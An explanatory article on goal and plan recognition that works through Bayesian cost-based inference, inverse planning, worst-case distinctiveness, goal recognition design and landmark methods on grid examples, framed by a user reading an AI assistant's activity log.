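# Inferring an agent's goal from part of its plan, and how the timing of explanations changes the inference

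## What does it mean to infer a goal from part of a plan?

Goal recognition is the task of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from some of its actions. People do this with one another all the time, and computer scientists have been writing programs to do it since the late 1970s. People who hand work to an AI assistant now have to do it too. Suppose a user tells an assistant with access to her mail and files to "sort out the Harlow contract by Friday". Harlow supplies her office with paper. Halfway through the job, she opens the activity log and sees that the assistant has searched her mail for messages from Harlow, opened last year's contract, and copied its prices into a new spreadsheet. She has to infer the assistant's goal from these steps, which could be the start of renewing the contract on better terms, moving the business to another supplier, or claiming back money that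 Harlow overcharged.

The *agent* in this case is the assistant; elsewhere it is a robot, a car or another person. The *observer* is the person or program that watches the agent and tries to work out its goal. An *action* is a single step, such as opening a file or moving one square. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition* (Freedman and Zilberstein, 2019) gives a stricter definition, in which each action must be possible in the situation produced by the earlier actions and the final situation must satisfy the goal. Where actions have no costs of their own, the cost of a plan is the number of actions in it. A *plan prefix* is the first steps of a plan, up to some point. The *plan space* contains all the plans open to the agent, and an *alternative* is a plan or choice that the agent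 could have taken but did not.

*Candidate goals* are the goals that the observer considers possible. People who build goal recognisers usually fix this set in advance. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, use the standard formal definition. A goal recognition problem consists of a description of the available actions and their effects, an initial situation, a finite set of candidate goals, and the observed actions in order. The recogniser then ranks the candidates or gives each a probability. The definition assumes that the true goal is in the set. The user with the Harlow contract can't assume this, because she has to think of the candidates herself, and if she doesn't think of a refund claim, she can't infer it by ruling out the others.

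The agent may also be wrong about what an action does. Early models of how a listener infers a speaker's plan assumed that the two had the same beliefs about actions. *A Model Of Plan Inference* dropped that assumption on the grounds that it often makes inference fail, for example when someone asks a question based on a plan that would not work. An observer who shares the speaker's mistake will not notice that the plan is faulty, and one who doesn't realize the speaker is mistaken may find no plan behind the question.

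### The next step, the reason for a step, and the goal

An observer can ask what the agent will do next, why it took a particular step, and what its overall goal is. The observer can answer the first two questions correctly and still be wrong about the goal. The three questions are easy to confuse because a person who understands an agent well can answer all of them.

In the Harlow case, the user correctly predicts that the assistant will copy the delivery terms into the spreadsheet next. If a colleague asks her why it copied the prices, she correctly answers that a table of contract terms needs them. But she wrongly concludes that the assistant is preparing to renew. It is building the table to request offers from rival firms, and the job will end with a letter giving Harlow notice. Renewing and leaving both require the same table, so her correct prediction and explanation gave her no reason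 to prefer one goal to the other, and she won't discover her mistake until the letter goes out.

Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, use the terms "predictable" and "legible" for this difference. A plan is predictable to the extent that, given a goal, its opening leaves few ways it could continue. It is legible to the extent that its opening leaves few goals it could be for. Predictability therefore starts from a goal the observer already has in mind. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that this need not be the agent's real goal, since the agent could be pursuing something else and achieve the expected goal on the way. The observer would then keep predicting correctly while being wrong about the agent's goal.

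A person who understands one step may also still not know what comes after it. In *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021), participants watched a video of what an agent had done and then received either all the key points of its coming plan or only the first, such as the need to fetch a key. They rated the explanations above 4 as reasons for the next action. The score for predicting the route was 3.38, and some participants wanted to know what would happen once the agent had the key. These scores measure how well people felt they understood, which is weaker evidence than asking them to name the goal and checking the answer.

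The same observed action can serve different goals, and the proper response often depends on which goal the agent has. Blaylock (2001), in *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, imagines a person who asks a robot "Do you have a watch?" If the person wants to know the time, the robot should tell him the time. If he is arguing with a friend about what sort of watches robots wear, the robot should tell him the brand. If he and the robot are trapped in a burning room and he is holding duct tape and a pencil, "yes" is enough.

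The field's terms are confusing here. Freedman and Zilberstein assign the question "what is the agent doing overall?" to plan recognition, "what is the agent doing at the moment?" to activity recognition, and "why is the agent doing this?" to intent recognition, which other researchers call goal recognition. They use "why" to ask about the overall goal, but a user who asks an assistant "why did you copy the prices?" may only want the reason for that step. Plan recognition and goal recognition also overlap. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) treats goal recognition as the narrower task, since an observer can identify the goal without knowing which of several plans the agent is using to reach it.

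### What the observer is missing

An observer who watches an agent live, from the start and without interruption, sees the opening of the plan and nothing after it. *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a navigation system that follows a car through a city. The car may be heading for a supermarket, a petrol station or a park. Its first two moves lie on the best route to all three, so the system cannot tell which is the destination, even though it has observed every move so far.

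At other times the observer sees scattered steps from anywhere in the plan. Freedman and Zilberstein list some ordinary causes: the observer blinks, the sensors cannot register a certain action, or a transcript mentions only the key actions. The definition that Gusmão and colleagues use is built for this case. If the full plan is $\langle a_1, \dots, a_m \rangle$, the observer receives

$$O = \langle a_{i_1}, \dots, a_{i_k} \rangle, \quad 1 \le i_1 < i_2 < \dots < i_k \le m,$$

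which means $k$ of the $m$ actions, in the right order, with gaps at any position. The observation percentage is $100 \cdot k/m$. A plan prefix is the special case in which the observer has exactly the actions $a_1$ to $a_k$.

Many goal recognition experiments report accuracy at 10%, 30% or 50% of the plan. In the benchmark that Gusmão and colleagues draw on, the designers produced these levels by keeping each action of a full plan with a probability equal to the percentage. The last action is then as likely to be kept as the first, and final actions tend to reveal the goal. So 30% of the plan in such a test is usually stronger evidence of the goal than the first 30% would be. The evidence can still be very limited. In the benchmark's Blocks World problems, which are about stacking blocks, the 10% level gives the recogniser an average of 1.8 actions from which to choose among about 20 candidate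 goals.

Gaps in what an observer sees also make it hard to tell whether two actions belong to the same plan. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) gives the example of a man who gets a gun. If hunting and robbing a bank are the only known plans that involve a gun, he must be doing one or the other. When the observer then learns that he has gone to a bank, he seems to be robbing it, but he could also be cashing a cheque on his way to a hunting trip. In Kautz's theory, the observer infers robbery by assuming that all the observed actions belong to one plan unless there is reason to think otherwise. An observer of an AI assistant would have to be more careful with that assumption, because the assistant may have several jobs open at once.

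An observer may also see every step of the chosen plan but none of the alternatives. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes "agent demonstrations", in which a robot shows its plan before it starts so that the user can propose a different one, but doesn't explain why it chose that plan. The user therefore can't tell whether an odd detour was the only way through or one choice among many.

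These gaps can occur together. The user has a plan prefix if the Harlow log records everything the assistant has done, and scattered steps if it leaves some out. She may be unable to tell which she has. Either way, the log doesn't list what else the assistant could have done.

### Explanations before, during and after

Besides watching the agent, an observer may receive an explanation. An *advance explanation* comes before the agent acts, a *concurrent explanation* while it acts, and a *retrospective explanation* after it has finished. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) mentions a proposal to choose among these times based on how attentive the recipient is. For AI agents, which take many actions in a row, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* lists more specific times: during planning, after planning but before execution, after some actions, after every action,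 or at the end.

When a plan has many actions, the timing of an explanation can be measured relative to one action or to the whole plan. *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) describes a study of automated driving that compared no explanation with explanations given seven seconds before an action of the car, one second before it, and seven seconds after it. These explanations are advance or retrospective relative to the action, but all of them are concurrent relative to the whole drive. Similarly, the robots in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) explain an action just before they carry it out if a person would probably find it surprising. The person hears about that action in advance, but she may be well into the task by then and may already have formed a view of the goal.

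*Thinking time* is how long an agent pauses before an action, which observers can use as evidence about its goal. Some papers on goal recognition call this "timing", but it has nothing to do with when an explanation is given. The term "post-hoc" can also mislead. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) uses it for an analysis done after a machine-learning model has finished learning, so the explanation could still reach the user before the agent acts.

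### Origins of the research

The field began with work that combined psychology and artificial intelligence. *The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) presented BELIEVER, a computer system that was also a psychological theory of how people understand the actions of others. Blaylock recounts the experiments behind it, in which participants read a description of someone's actions and paused at certain points to summarise what he was trying to do. They gave a single guess even when much was still uncertain, sometimes a vague one such as "John is getting something to eat", and replaced it when a later action contradicted it. Most programs since then have instead kept many hypotheses and ruled some out as they observed more actions.

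During the 1980s researchers built plan recognition into systems for understanding stories, holding conversations and helping computer users. In 1981 Cohen, Perrault and Allen drew a distinction, still used today, between "keyhole" recognition, where the agent is unaware of the observer or indifferent to being watched, and "intended" recognition, where the agent acts so as to make its plans clear. Kautz then formalised plan recognition in general logical terms as the inverse of planning, in which observed actions are matched against a library of known plans. In 2009 Ramírez and Geffner showed how to replace the library with a description of the possible actions, from which the recogniser computes plans for each goal. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe had already taken a similar approach in cognitive science. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (2007), they modelled human observers as reasoning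 backwards from actions to the goals that would have produced them, and tested the models in two experiments.

Research on explaining automated plans to people addresses the same problem from the agent's side. For example, *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) splits an explanation into parts that a robot delivers while the plan is under way. One version aims to make the plan prefix understandable, and another only the next action. By contrast, when *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) surveyed recognition methods, most were still keyhole methods, which assume that the observed agent does not try to influence the observer's inference. A user who reads an assistant's log is also doing keyhole recognition until the assistant starts to explain itself.

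### A robot with two possible goals

We can work through the calculations by hand in a small example. A robot starts at (0,0) on a grid without obstacles, and each action moves it one square up, down, left or right. Goal A is two squares to the left and five up, at (-2,5). Goal B is two squares to the right and five up, at (2,5). Each goal is seven moves from the start, and the layout is symmetrical about the robot's starting column.

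The observer knows the grid, the starting square and the position of both goals, and sees each move as the robot makes it. She does not know which goal the robot is heading for. One plan for goal A is to go two squares left and then five up, and another is to go five up and then two left.

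## How is a goal worked out from a few actions?

Suppose the robot on the grid moves up three squares and then one square to the right. Most observers would now guess that it is heading for goal B, because the last move brings it closer to B and takes it further from A. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, turns this guess into a number. For each candidate goal $G$, the observer needs a *prior* $P(G)$, which is the probability she gives the goal before she sees the agent act. She also needs a *likelihood* $P(O \mid G)$, which is the probability that the agent would take the observed actions $O$ if $G$ were its goal. The *posterior*, the probability she should give the goal afterwards, is

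$$P(G \mid O) = \frac{P(G)\,P(O \mid G)}{\sum_{G'} P(G')\,P(O \mid G')}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates. In words, she multiplies prior by likelihood for each goal and then divides by the total, so that the posteriors add up to 1.

An action changes the goals' posterior probabilities only if it is more likely under some goals than others. In the Harlow case, copying the prices is about equally likely whether the goal is to renew or to change supplier, so it barely changes the relative probability of those two goals.

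Most researchers give every candidate goal the same prior probability. In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) argue that the prior should reflect what the observer knows about the goals, such as whether the agent can reach them.

### From the cost of a plan to a probability

The likelihood is harder to find. An observer could estimate it from records of what agents with each goal have done, but she often has none. She can instead calculate it with a *planner*, a program that finds an efficient sequence of actions from a starting situation to a goal. This calculation assumes that a roughly efficient agent seldom takes steps that make its goal harder to reach.

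Let $c(G)$ be the cost of the cheapest plan for $G$, and $c(G,O)$ the cost of the cheapest plan for $G$ that includes the observed actions. The difference between them is the *extra cost*. The simplest rule is then

$$P(G \mid O) \propto P(G)\, e^{-b\,[c(G,O) - c(G)]}$$

where $\propto$ means "is proportional to", so the observer still has to divide by the total. The positive number $b$ expresses how efficient she takes the agent to be.

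The exponential comes from assuming that an agent with goal $G$ follows any given plan with probability proportional to $e^{-b \times \text{cost}}$, so that each additional unit of cost makes a plan less likely by the same factor. The likelihood of $O$ is then the sum of $e^{-b \times \text{cost}}$ over the plans for $G$ that include $O$, divided by the same sum over all plans for $G$. If the lowest-cost plan in each sum is much likelier than the rest, each sum is close to its largest term. Keeping only those terms gives $e^{-b\,c(G,O)} / e^{-b\,c(G)}$, which is the factor in the rule.

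For the robot, take equal priors and $b = 1$. After three moves up it stands at (0,3). It needs four more moves to reach either goal, which makes seven in total, the same as the cheapest plan from the start. The extra cost is 0 for both goals and each keeps a posterior of 0.5. After the move to the right it stands at (1,3). It can still reach B in seven moves altogether, but A now takes nine. The extra cost is 0 for B and 2 for A, so

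$$P(B \mid O) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

A second move to the right raises the extra cost of A to 4 and the posterior of B to 0.98.

With $b = 0.2$, the first move to the right raises the probability of B to only $1/(1 + e^{-0.4})$, about 0.60, and the second raises it to 0.69. The strength of the evidence from the same moves therefore depends on $b$, which the observer has to choose. As $b$ approaches 0, the observer ignores the actions and keeps her priors. As $b$ becomes very large, she excludes every goal with a higher extra cost than the best candidate.

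The inference also depends on the prior. If the robot has gone to A on nine of its last ten trips, the observer might start with a probability of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. With $b = 1$, the first move to the right then raises B to 0.45, still below A's 0.55, and the second raises it to 0.86.

When an observer has seen only the first steps of a plan, the best plan for a given goal that includes those steps is the steps themselves followed by the best continuation from the agent's present position. Alshehri and colleagues use a recogniser that repeats this calculation after every step. In their example of a car in a city, a right turn makes the park less likely, and driving past the turn-off for the petrol station then makes the supermarket the most likely goal.

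The steps taken so far add the same amount to the total for every goal, so they cancel out when the goals are compared. In 2017 Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, proved that an observer who knows where a traveller started can rank the destinations from the traveller's current position alone. Someone who looks away and then finds the robot at (1,3) can work out the same 0.88 for B as someone who watched every move. Masters and Sardina suggest that airport security staff could calculate in advance where in a terminal a passenger is most likely to be heading for a particular gate, and concentrate on those places.

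### Ramírez and Geffner's two versions

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) introduced the first method of this kind, which did not use probabilities. It kept a goal only if at least one optimal (lowest-cost) plan for that goal included all the observed actions. In one example, an agent has a stack of six lettered blocks and may be trying to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". An optimal plan for each word has a cost of 14. The observer sees the agent lift T off A, lift R off E and later pick up T. Only "tray" has a plan of cost 14 that contains these three actions, so the method keeps only that goal.

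This rule fails as soon as the agent makes a small detour. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, gave the example of an agent that wanders slightly on its way to one of six squares. The observed path does not fit a shortest path to any of them, so the 2009 rule would exclude all six, including the true one. Their new version gives each goal a probability. It compares the cheapest plan that includes the observations with the cheapest plan that does not, whose cost we can write as $c(G,\neg O)$:

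$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b\,[c(G,O) - c(G,\neg O)]}}$$

If the two plans have the same cost, the likelihood is 0.5. It falls towards 0 as the cost of the plan with the observed actions increases, and rises towards 1 as the cost of the plan without them increases.

Ordinary planners don't take observations as input, so Ramírez and Geffner add a marker to the planning problem for each observed action. A marker switches on when the plan contains its action after all the earlier observed ones, so the last marker is on only if the plan includes every observation in order. For each candidate goal, the observer runs the planner twice, once requiring the last marker to be on when the plan reaches the goal and once requiring it to be off. Other actions may come between the observed ones, so the method also works when the observer sees only scattered steps.

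For the robot at (1,3), this version gives B a posterior of about 0.81, which is less than 0.88. Reaching B takes seven moves with the observed actions and seven without them, so its likelihood is 0.5. Reaching A takes nine with them and seven without, so its likelihood is $1/(1 + e^2)$, or about 0.12. The posterior of B is therefore $0.5/(0.5 + 0.12)$.

The two rules' results differ more if we add a goal C at (0,5), straight ahead of the robot. After three moves up, the extra cost is 0 for all three goals, so the simple rule gives each one third. Ramírez and Geffner's version gives C 0.47 and the others 0.27 each. They favor C because it predicts the moves better. An efficient robot going to C has to move straight up, whereas one going to A or B could have started sideways.

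Masters and Sardina showed that, in path-finding, the two cost differences disagree only when every cheapest plan for a goal includes the observed actions, as in this case. If some cheapest plan lacks them, $c(G,\neg O)$ equals $c(G)$ and the differences are the same. Masters and Sardina consider disagreement rare and recommend the simple difference, which took less than a quarter of the time in their tests on maps of connected rooms. Even when the differences are the same, the two rules can give different posteriors because they convert costs into likelihoods differently, which is why B gets 0.88 from one and 0.81 from the other.

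They also object that Ramírez and Geffner's version captures the point about C only in this extreme case. In one of their examples, one goal has two shortest paths and another has 3,003. Seeing the agent on a path that leads to both should favour the goal with two, but the formula gives the goals equal probability. This happens because the formula uses only one optimal plan of each kind and doesn't count how many there are, as Ramírez and Geffner had acknowledged. The simple rule has the same weakness.

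### Inverse planning in psychology

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum developed inverse planning, their model of human observers, independently. In the 2009 version, the observer also applies Bayes' rule to the costs of plans. The main difference from Ramírez and Geffner is that the likelihood comes from single actions instead of whole plans. If $q_G(s,a)$ is the cost of the cheapest plan for $G$ that starts in situation $s$ with action $a$, the agent takes that action with probability

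$$P(a \mid s, G) = \frac{e^{-b\,q_G(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-b\,q_G(s,a')}}$$

and the likelihood of a plan prefix is the product of these probabilities.

At (0,3) the robot can move in four directions. If its goal is B, moving up or right keeps it on a shortest path, and moving down or left adds two moves. With $b = 1$, the probability of moving right is about 0.44. If its goal is A, moving right is one of two wasteful moves and has a probability of about 0.06. The three earlier moves up are equally likely under both goals, so the posterior of B is again 0.88. When goal C is included, the answer differs from those of both cost rules because inverse planning depends on how many good moves the robot had at each step.

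| Posterior, with equal priors | Simple cost rule | Ramírez and Geffner | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| B after three moves up and one right, $b = 1$ | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| B after the same moves, $b = 0.2$ | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| C, if added as a third goal, after three moves up, $b = 1$ | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

Ramírez and Geffner point out two practical drawbacks of inverse planning. The observer must know the cost of every action in every situation for every goal, and she must see the agent's actions from the start without gaps. Whether the model matches people's own inferences is a separate question.

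All three methods assume that the true goal is among the candidates, that the agent has one goal and is nearly efficient, and that the observer knows which actions are possible.

### If the true goal is not among the candidates

Suppose the robot is going to a charging point at (4,3), which the observer has not considered as a possible goal. It moves up three squares and then right four. By the second move to the right, the simple rule with $b = 1$ gives B a posterior of 0.98. The next two moves take the robot away from both A and B, so B's posterior stays at 0.98. The candidates' posteriors must add up to 1, and B still explains the moves much better than A, though neither explains them well.

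The observer can notice the problem by looking at the number of extra moves for each goal before turning these numbers into posteriors. By the time the robot reaches the charging point, even B requires 4 extra moves on a journey that should have taken seven. If she then adds the charging point to her candidates with an equal prior, its posterior is 0.98, because the robot made no extra moves to reach it.

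But if every candidate goal has a high extra cost, an observer can't tell from the costs alone whether the agent is inefficient or has a goal the observer left out. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, imagine a cook who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup, and who heats the oven. They call this irrational because it helps with none of the three dishes, but the cook could also be baking bread.

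An observer can also miss the true goal by ruling out goals that the agent cannot reach, as classical planners do automatically. Zhang and colleagues describe a security guard who sees someone stop for a long time outside a locked door. The person may be trying to get into the conference room behind it, even though they currently cannot. Their recogniser keeps such goals as candidates. Its planner searches for a way to reach the goal and stops when it has found no new situations for a certain number of steps. This lets the observer estimate how someone would behave before realising that the goal was out of reach.

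That allows for impossible goals but not for goals the observer has failed to list. Recent learning methods have the same limit. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) replaces the planner with behaviour learned from examples, but still trains and tests its recogniser on a closed set of goals.

### If the agent is not efficient

Ramírez and Geffner's formula can make an observer more sure of the goal when the agent behaves erratically, although the observer should become less sure. Masters and Sardina tested it on an agent that sets off towards one of three goals, reaches a certain square and then keeps walking in loops back to it. The loops are not evidence for any of the goals, but with $b = 1$, the probability of the leading goal rose from 0.969 on the first visit to the square to 0.984 on the second. With $b = 0.1$, it rose from 0.42 on the first visit to 0.48 on the tenth.

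The same thing happens to the robot. If it walks a four-move loop back to (1,3), its extra cost rises by 4 for both goals. Under Ramírez and Geffner's version, the posterior of B rises from 0.81 to 0.88. This is because a goal with no extra cost gets a likelihood of only 0.5, a ceiling that limits B's posterior at first but no longer matters once both extra costs are large. The simple rule does better because it keeps the posterior at 0.88, though an observer who has just watched the robot walk in a loop might reasonably trust the cost rule less than before.

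Masters and Sardina propose a formula that lowers the observer's confidence as the agent's behaviour becomes less efficient for every candidate goal. The ranking of the goals stays the same, but their probabilities move closer together. The observer can also treat a drop in confidence as a sign that the agent may be trying to deceive her.

Some agents are inefficient in a regular way, so their habits are evidence of their goals. Elhadad and colleagues describe a person who leaves home either for a grocery to the north-east or for work to the south-east. Two routes to the grocery take equally long, but she always chooses the one that goes north first, through a park. One day she walks east. A recogniser based only on efficiency assigns both destinations the same probability, but one that has learned her habits correctly assigns work a higher probability.

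One system learns from demonstrations how an agent typically behaves on the way to each goal, and picks the goal whose typical behaviour is closest to the observed actions. In one test, the agent made needless turns before every action. With six candidate goals and 30% of the path visible, one version of the system scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an older recogniser trained on efficient behaviour scored 0.57. With two goals and only 10% of the path visible, the older recogniser was slightly ahead, at 0.83 to 0.80. The researchers generated the demonstrations and the test paths by the same procedure, so the agent's habits matched in both. The method requires examples of the agent pursuing each goal.

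Agents may also be inefficient because planning is difficult. In Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes to marked squares, a careless push can permanently trap a box in a corner. No plan that includes this push reaches the player's real goal, so the extra cost of that goal becomes infinite and the cost rule gives it a probability of zero. A better model of the player would allow for mistakes.

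Zhang and colleagues use a planner that looks ahead a limited distance, acts and then plans again. They first compared it with people solving Sokoban puzzles, some of which had no solution. Most people seemed to plan as they went along, and they took about 15 steps on average to recognise that a puzzle was impossible. The planner took about 36, so it resembles human players only roughly in this respect. It matched them more closely on a simpler measure. At the key step of certain puzzles, 88% of participants made the move that the researchers expected for the goal, compared with 82% for the planner.

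Human observers may also rely less on efficiency than these formulas do. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* discusses experiments in which people often identified the goal quickly when the motion was far from efficient and took longer when it was efficient.

### If the observer is wrong about the possible actions

The extra cost depends on what the observer believes the agent can do. If a wall on the robot's grid blocks the way up from row 3 to row 4, everywhere from the robot's starting column to the western edge, the shortest route to A also goes three squares up and one to the right, then up and back to the left. An observer who knows about the wall finds no extra cost for either goal and stays at 0.5. An observer who doesn't know about it repeats the earlier calculation, which is correct for a grid without the wall, and arrives at 0.88 for B.

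She would also need to know what the robot's map contains. Ramírez and Geffner assume that the agent and the observer both have complete information about the initial situation. If the robot has no record of the wall, its moves are efficient on a grid without the wall, so the observer should calculate the costs on that grid.

For programs, the equivalent of the map is the *domain model*, which describes the actions, their conditions and their effects. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* criticises most recognisers for assuming that this model is complete and correct, and develops two alternatives. For actions that people describe in words and symbols, the model can mark a condition or effect as possible rather than certain. The recogniser takes these possible conditions and effects into account when it identifies *landmarks*, which are facts or actions that every plan for a goal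 must include. In tests on models with information deliberately removed, this worked better than the original landmark methods at most levels of incompleteness. For continuous movement, a program learns from past observations how each action changes the situation, and the recogniser uses this learned approximation instead of exact rules.

Elhadad and colleagues' simplest version learns only to copy the demonstrations, so it needs no domain model describing the actions' effects and avoids the errors such a model can contain. However, if someone builds a new wall, the observer needs new demonstrations, whereas with a planner she only has to correct the map.

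### If the agent has more than one goal

The robot may have parcels for both A and B. The shortest route to both takes 11 moves, seven to the first goal and four from there to the other. Going up three squares and right one is consistent with taking this route and visiting B first. An observer who considers only A and B gives B a probability of 0.88. If the robot has both parcels, she is right about its next stop but wrong about the whole job. If she adds "both" as a third candidate with an equal prior, the simple rule gives 0.47 to B alone, 0.47 to both and 0.06 to A alone. To distinguish the first two, she has to wait and see whether the robot continues to A after reaching B.

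Ramírez and Geffner's method can handle combined goals, since a planner can search for a plan that achieves several goals at once. In their tests on computer intrusions, the candidates included combinations of up to three attacks on different servers. But ten separate goals give 1,023 possible combinations, and the observer needs a prior probability for each.

Combining goals also doesn't show which one the agent puts first when they conflict. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a self-driving car that is changing lanes but brakes to a halt when another vehicle cuts in. An observer looking for a single goal might take the braking as evidence that the car was never going to change lanes. In Montese's explanation, the car had two goals, changing lanes and staying safe, and put safety first when they conflicted.

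Montese's method builds a graph from records of the car's behaviour, showing how often each action leads from one situation to another. For every possible goal, the graph gives the probability that the car will go on to fulfil it. Several goals can have a high probability at the same time because these probabilities, unlike posteriors over rival goals, don't have to sum to 1. A high probability can also mean that the goal is easy to fulfil from the car's current situation, so Montese is working on a comparison with the highest probability the car could reach if it chose every action to fulfil that goal.

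## How much of a plan must be seen before one goal stands out?

How much of a plan an observer must see to identify the goal depends on when a *diagnostic action* occurs. This is an action much more likely under one candidate goal than under the others, and it can come at the start of a plan, near the end or not at all. The robot on the grid makes seven moves to reach either of its goals. If it turns right at once, the simple cost rule with $b = 1$ gives goal B a probability of 0.88 after one move. The probability is still 0.5 after five moves if the robot goes straight up until it has to turn.

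How much of the plan the observer must see also depends on where the goals are. If A and B were at (-5,2) and (5,2), also seven moves from the start, an efficient robot would have to turn by its third move. If they were at (-1,6) and (1,6), it could go up six times and turn on the last move. If the observer then adds goal C at (0,5), straight ahead of the robot, the whole five-move plan for reaching C is also the beginning of a shortest route to A and to B, so she can be sure the goal is C only when the robot stops there.

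### The longest a goal can stay unclear

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, introduced a measure of how long an efficient agent can act before its goal becomes clear. They call a sequence of actions non-distinctive if it is the beginning of an optimal plan for one goal and also of an optimal plan for another. The *worst-case distinctiveness* of a setting, or wcd, is the length of the longest such sequence:

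$$\text{wcd} = \max \{\, |\pi| : \pi \text{ begins optimal plans for two different goals} \,\}$$

Despite the name, a high value means that the goals are hard to tell apart. For the robot, the value is 5. Every shortest route has five moves up, plus two left to reach A or two right to reach B. Routes to A and B can share only the upward moves, so the robot can make at most five moves before a sideways move reveals its goal.

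The worst case can be rare. The robot has 21 shortest routes to B, and only one of them begins with all five upward moves. If it picks a route at random from these, it makes 1.7 upward moves on average before its first turn, and on six of the routes it turns immediately. The measure therefore gives the longest an observer might have to wait, which can be much longer than her usual wait. It also assumes that the agent follows an optimal plan, that each action has a known outcome, and that she sees every action.

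Comparing all the optimal plans for every goal takes too long in large problems, so Keren and colleagues found a way to calculate the wcd with an ordinary planner. The planner finds routes for two robots that set out together, one heading for A and the other for B. It minimizes their total number of moves, minus 0.1 for each move they make together. Five shared moves lower the total by only 0.5, less than a single extra move would add, so the robots keep to their shortest routes. Among those routes, the lowest total comes from the pair that stays together longest, and the number of moves before they separate is the wcd. With more than two goals, the planner does this for each pair and keeps the largest result. On grid problems this took 0.4 seconds on average, compared with 20.3 seconds for a search that extended the shared sequences one action at a time.

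### Changing the surroundings

Someone who controls the setting can change it in advance so that agents reveal their goals sooner. Keren and colleagues call this *goal recognition design*. In their example, an airport hall has one entrance and two gates, one for domestic and one for international flights. Passengers can walk four steps straight ahead before they have to turn towards their gate. A barrier in front of the entrance makes them turn at once, without making either gate further away. In general, the method removes actions to make the wcd as low as possible without raising the lowest cost of reaching any goal. If several sets of removals do equally well, it chooses the smallest.

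In the robot's case, blocking only the square at (0,1), directly above the start, removes 15 of the 21 shortest routes to each goal. The other six begin with a sideways move, so the wcd falls from 5 to 0. They still take seven moves, so the robot doesn't have to travel further.

Such an easy fix is often unavailable. Keren and colleagues searched for one in hundreds of benchmark problems, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Their better search method found an improvement in 47% of the problems in one grid domain and 21% in another, but in only 14% of delivery problems and 9% of problems about stacking blocks into words. The time limit may have caused some of the failures, since the search finished in only 63% of the block problems.

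An agent can also reveal its goal without revealing its route. Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, compare the two on a grid like the robot's, where the agent can take four steps without revealing its goal. Removing one move makes the goal clear from the first step, though the agent still has several routes to choose from. It takes three removals to leave only one best route to each goal, so that the first step also reveals the route. Redesign can also protect an agent's privacy. Removing four moves forces any efficient agent on this grid to take four steps before an observer can tell where it is going.

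Blocking the square guarantees early recognition only if the robot is efficient. Suppose the robot may take up to nine moves. It could go right once, up four times, left once and up once, reaching (0,5) after seven moves with both goals two moves away. The first move right would raise the probability of B to 0.88, but at (0,5) it would be back at 0.5. This route doesn't cross the blocked square, so the wcd for a robot that may waste two moves is 7 with or without the block.

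Keren et al., in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (2015), extended the measure to agents that waste steps, whether deliberately or naively. Pozanco and colleagues do so by including all plans up to a chosen multiple of the optimal length. A simple limit on wasted steps may not capture the patterns in people's inefficiency, so Kasumba, Yu and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024), trained a model on human behaviour instead. They recruited 200 online workers to play 15 navigation games each on a grid of 36 squares. The model predicted 84% of the moves made by workers whose games were not in its training data, compared with 71% for a model that always takes a shortest route. Part of this gap may arise because a model that picks one shortest route will be wrong about a person who picks another of the same length.

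In a second experiment, another 200 workers walked to assigned goals in 30 grids. One group had the original grids and the other three had versions redesigned by different methods. Kasumba and colleagues counted the actions shared by pairs of workers who had different goals in the same grid. The grids redesigned with the learned model of human behaviour generally produced the least overlap. However, the researchers allowed up to 20 changes per grid and didn't require every route to stay as short as before, so the experiment doesn't show how much they could have reduced the overlap without making any routes longer.

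### Landmarks and benchmark results

Large benchmark tests measure how often programs identify the goal after seeing 10%, 30% or more of a plan. Many of these programs use landmarks, facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, give the example of an agent that stacks lettered blocks to spell "red", "bed" or "sad". E on top of D is a landmark for both "red" and "bed". R on top of E is a landmark for "red" alone, but the agent puts R there with its last action. They point out that the goal is obvious from the full plan but not if the observer misses that action.

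The simplest landmark method scores each goal by the proportion of its landmarks that the agent has reached. On the robot's grid, every route to B must enter each of rows 1 to 5 and columns 1 and 2, so B has seven landmarks. Goal A has the same five rows and columns -1 and -2. Three moves up give both goals a score of 3 out of 7. A move to the right then raises B to 4 out of 7 and leaves A at 3. A second method gives more weight to landmarks that fewer goals share. If each shared row counts for half, the same four moves put B ahead by 2.5 to 1.5, which is a clearer lead.

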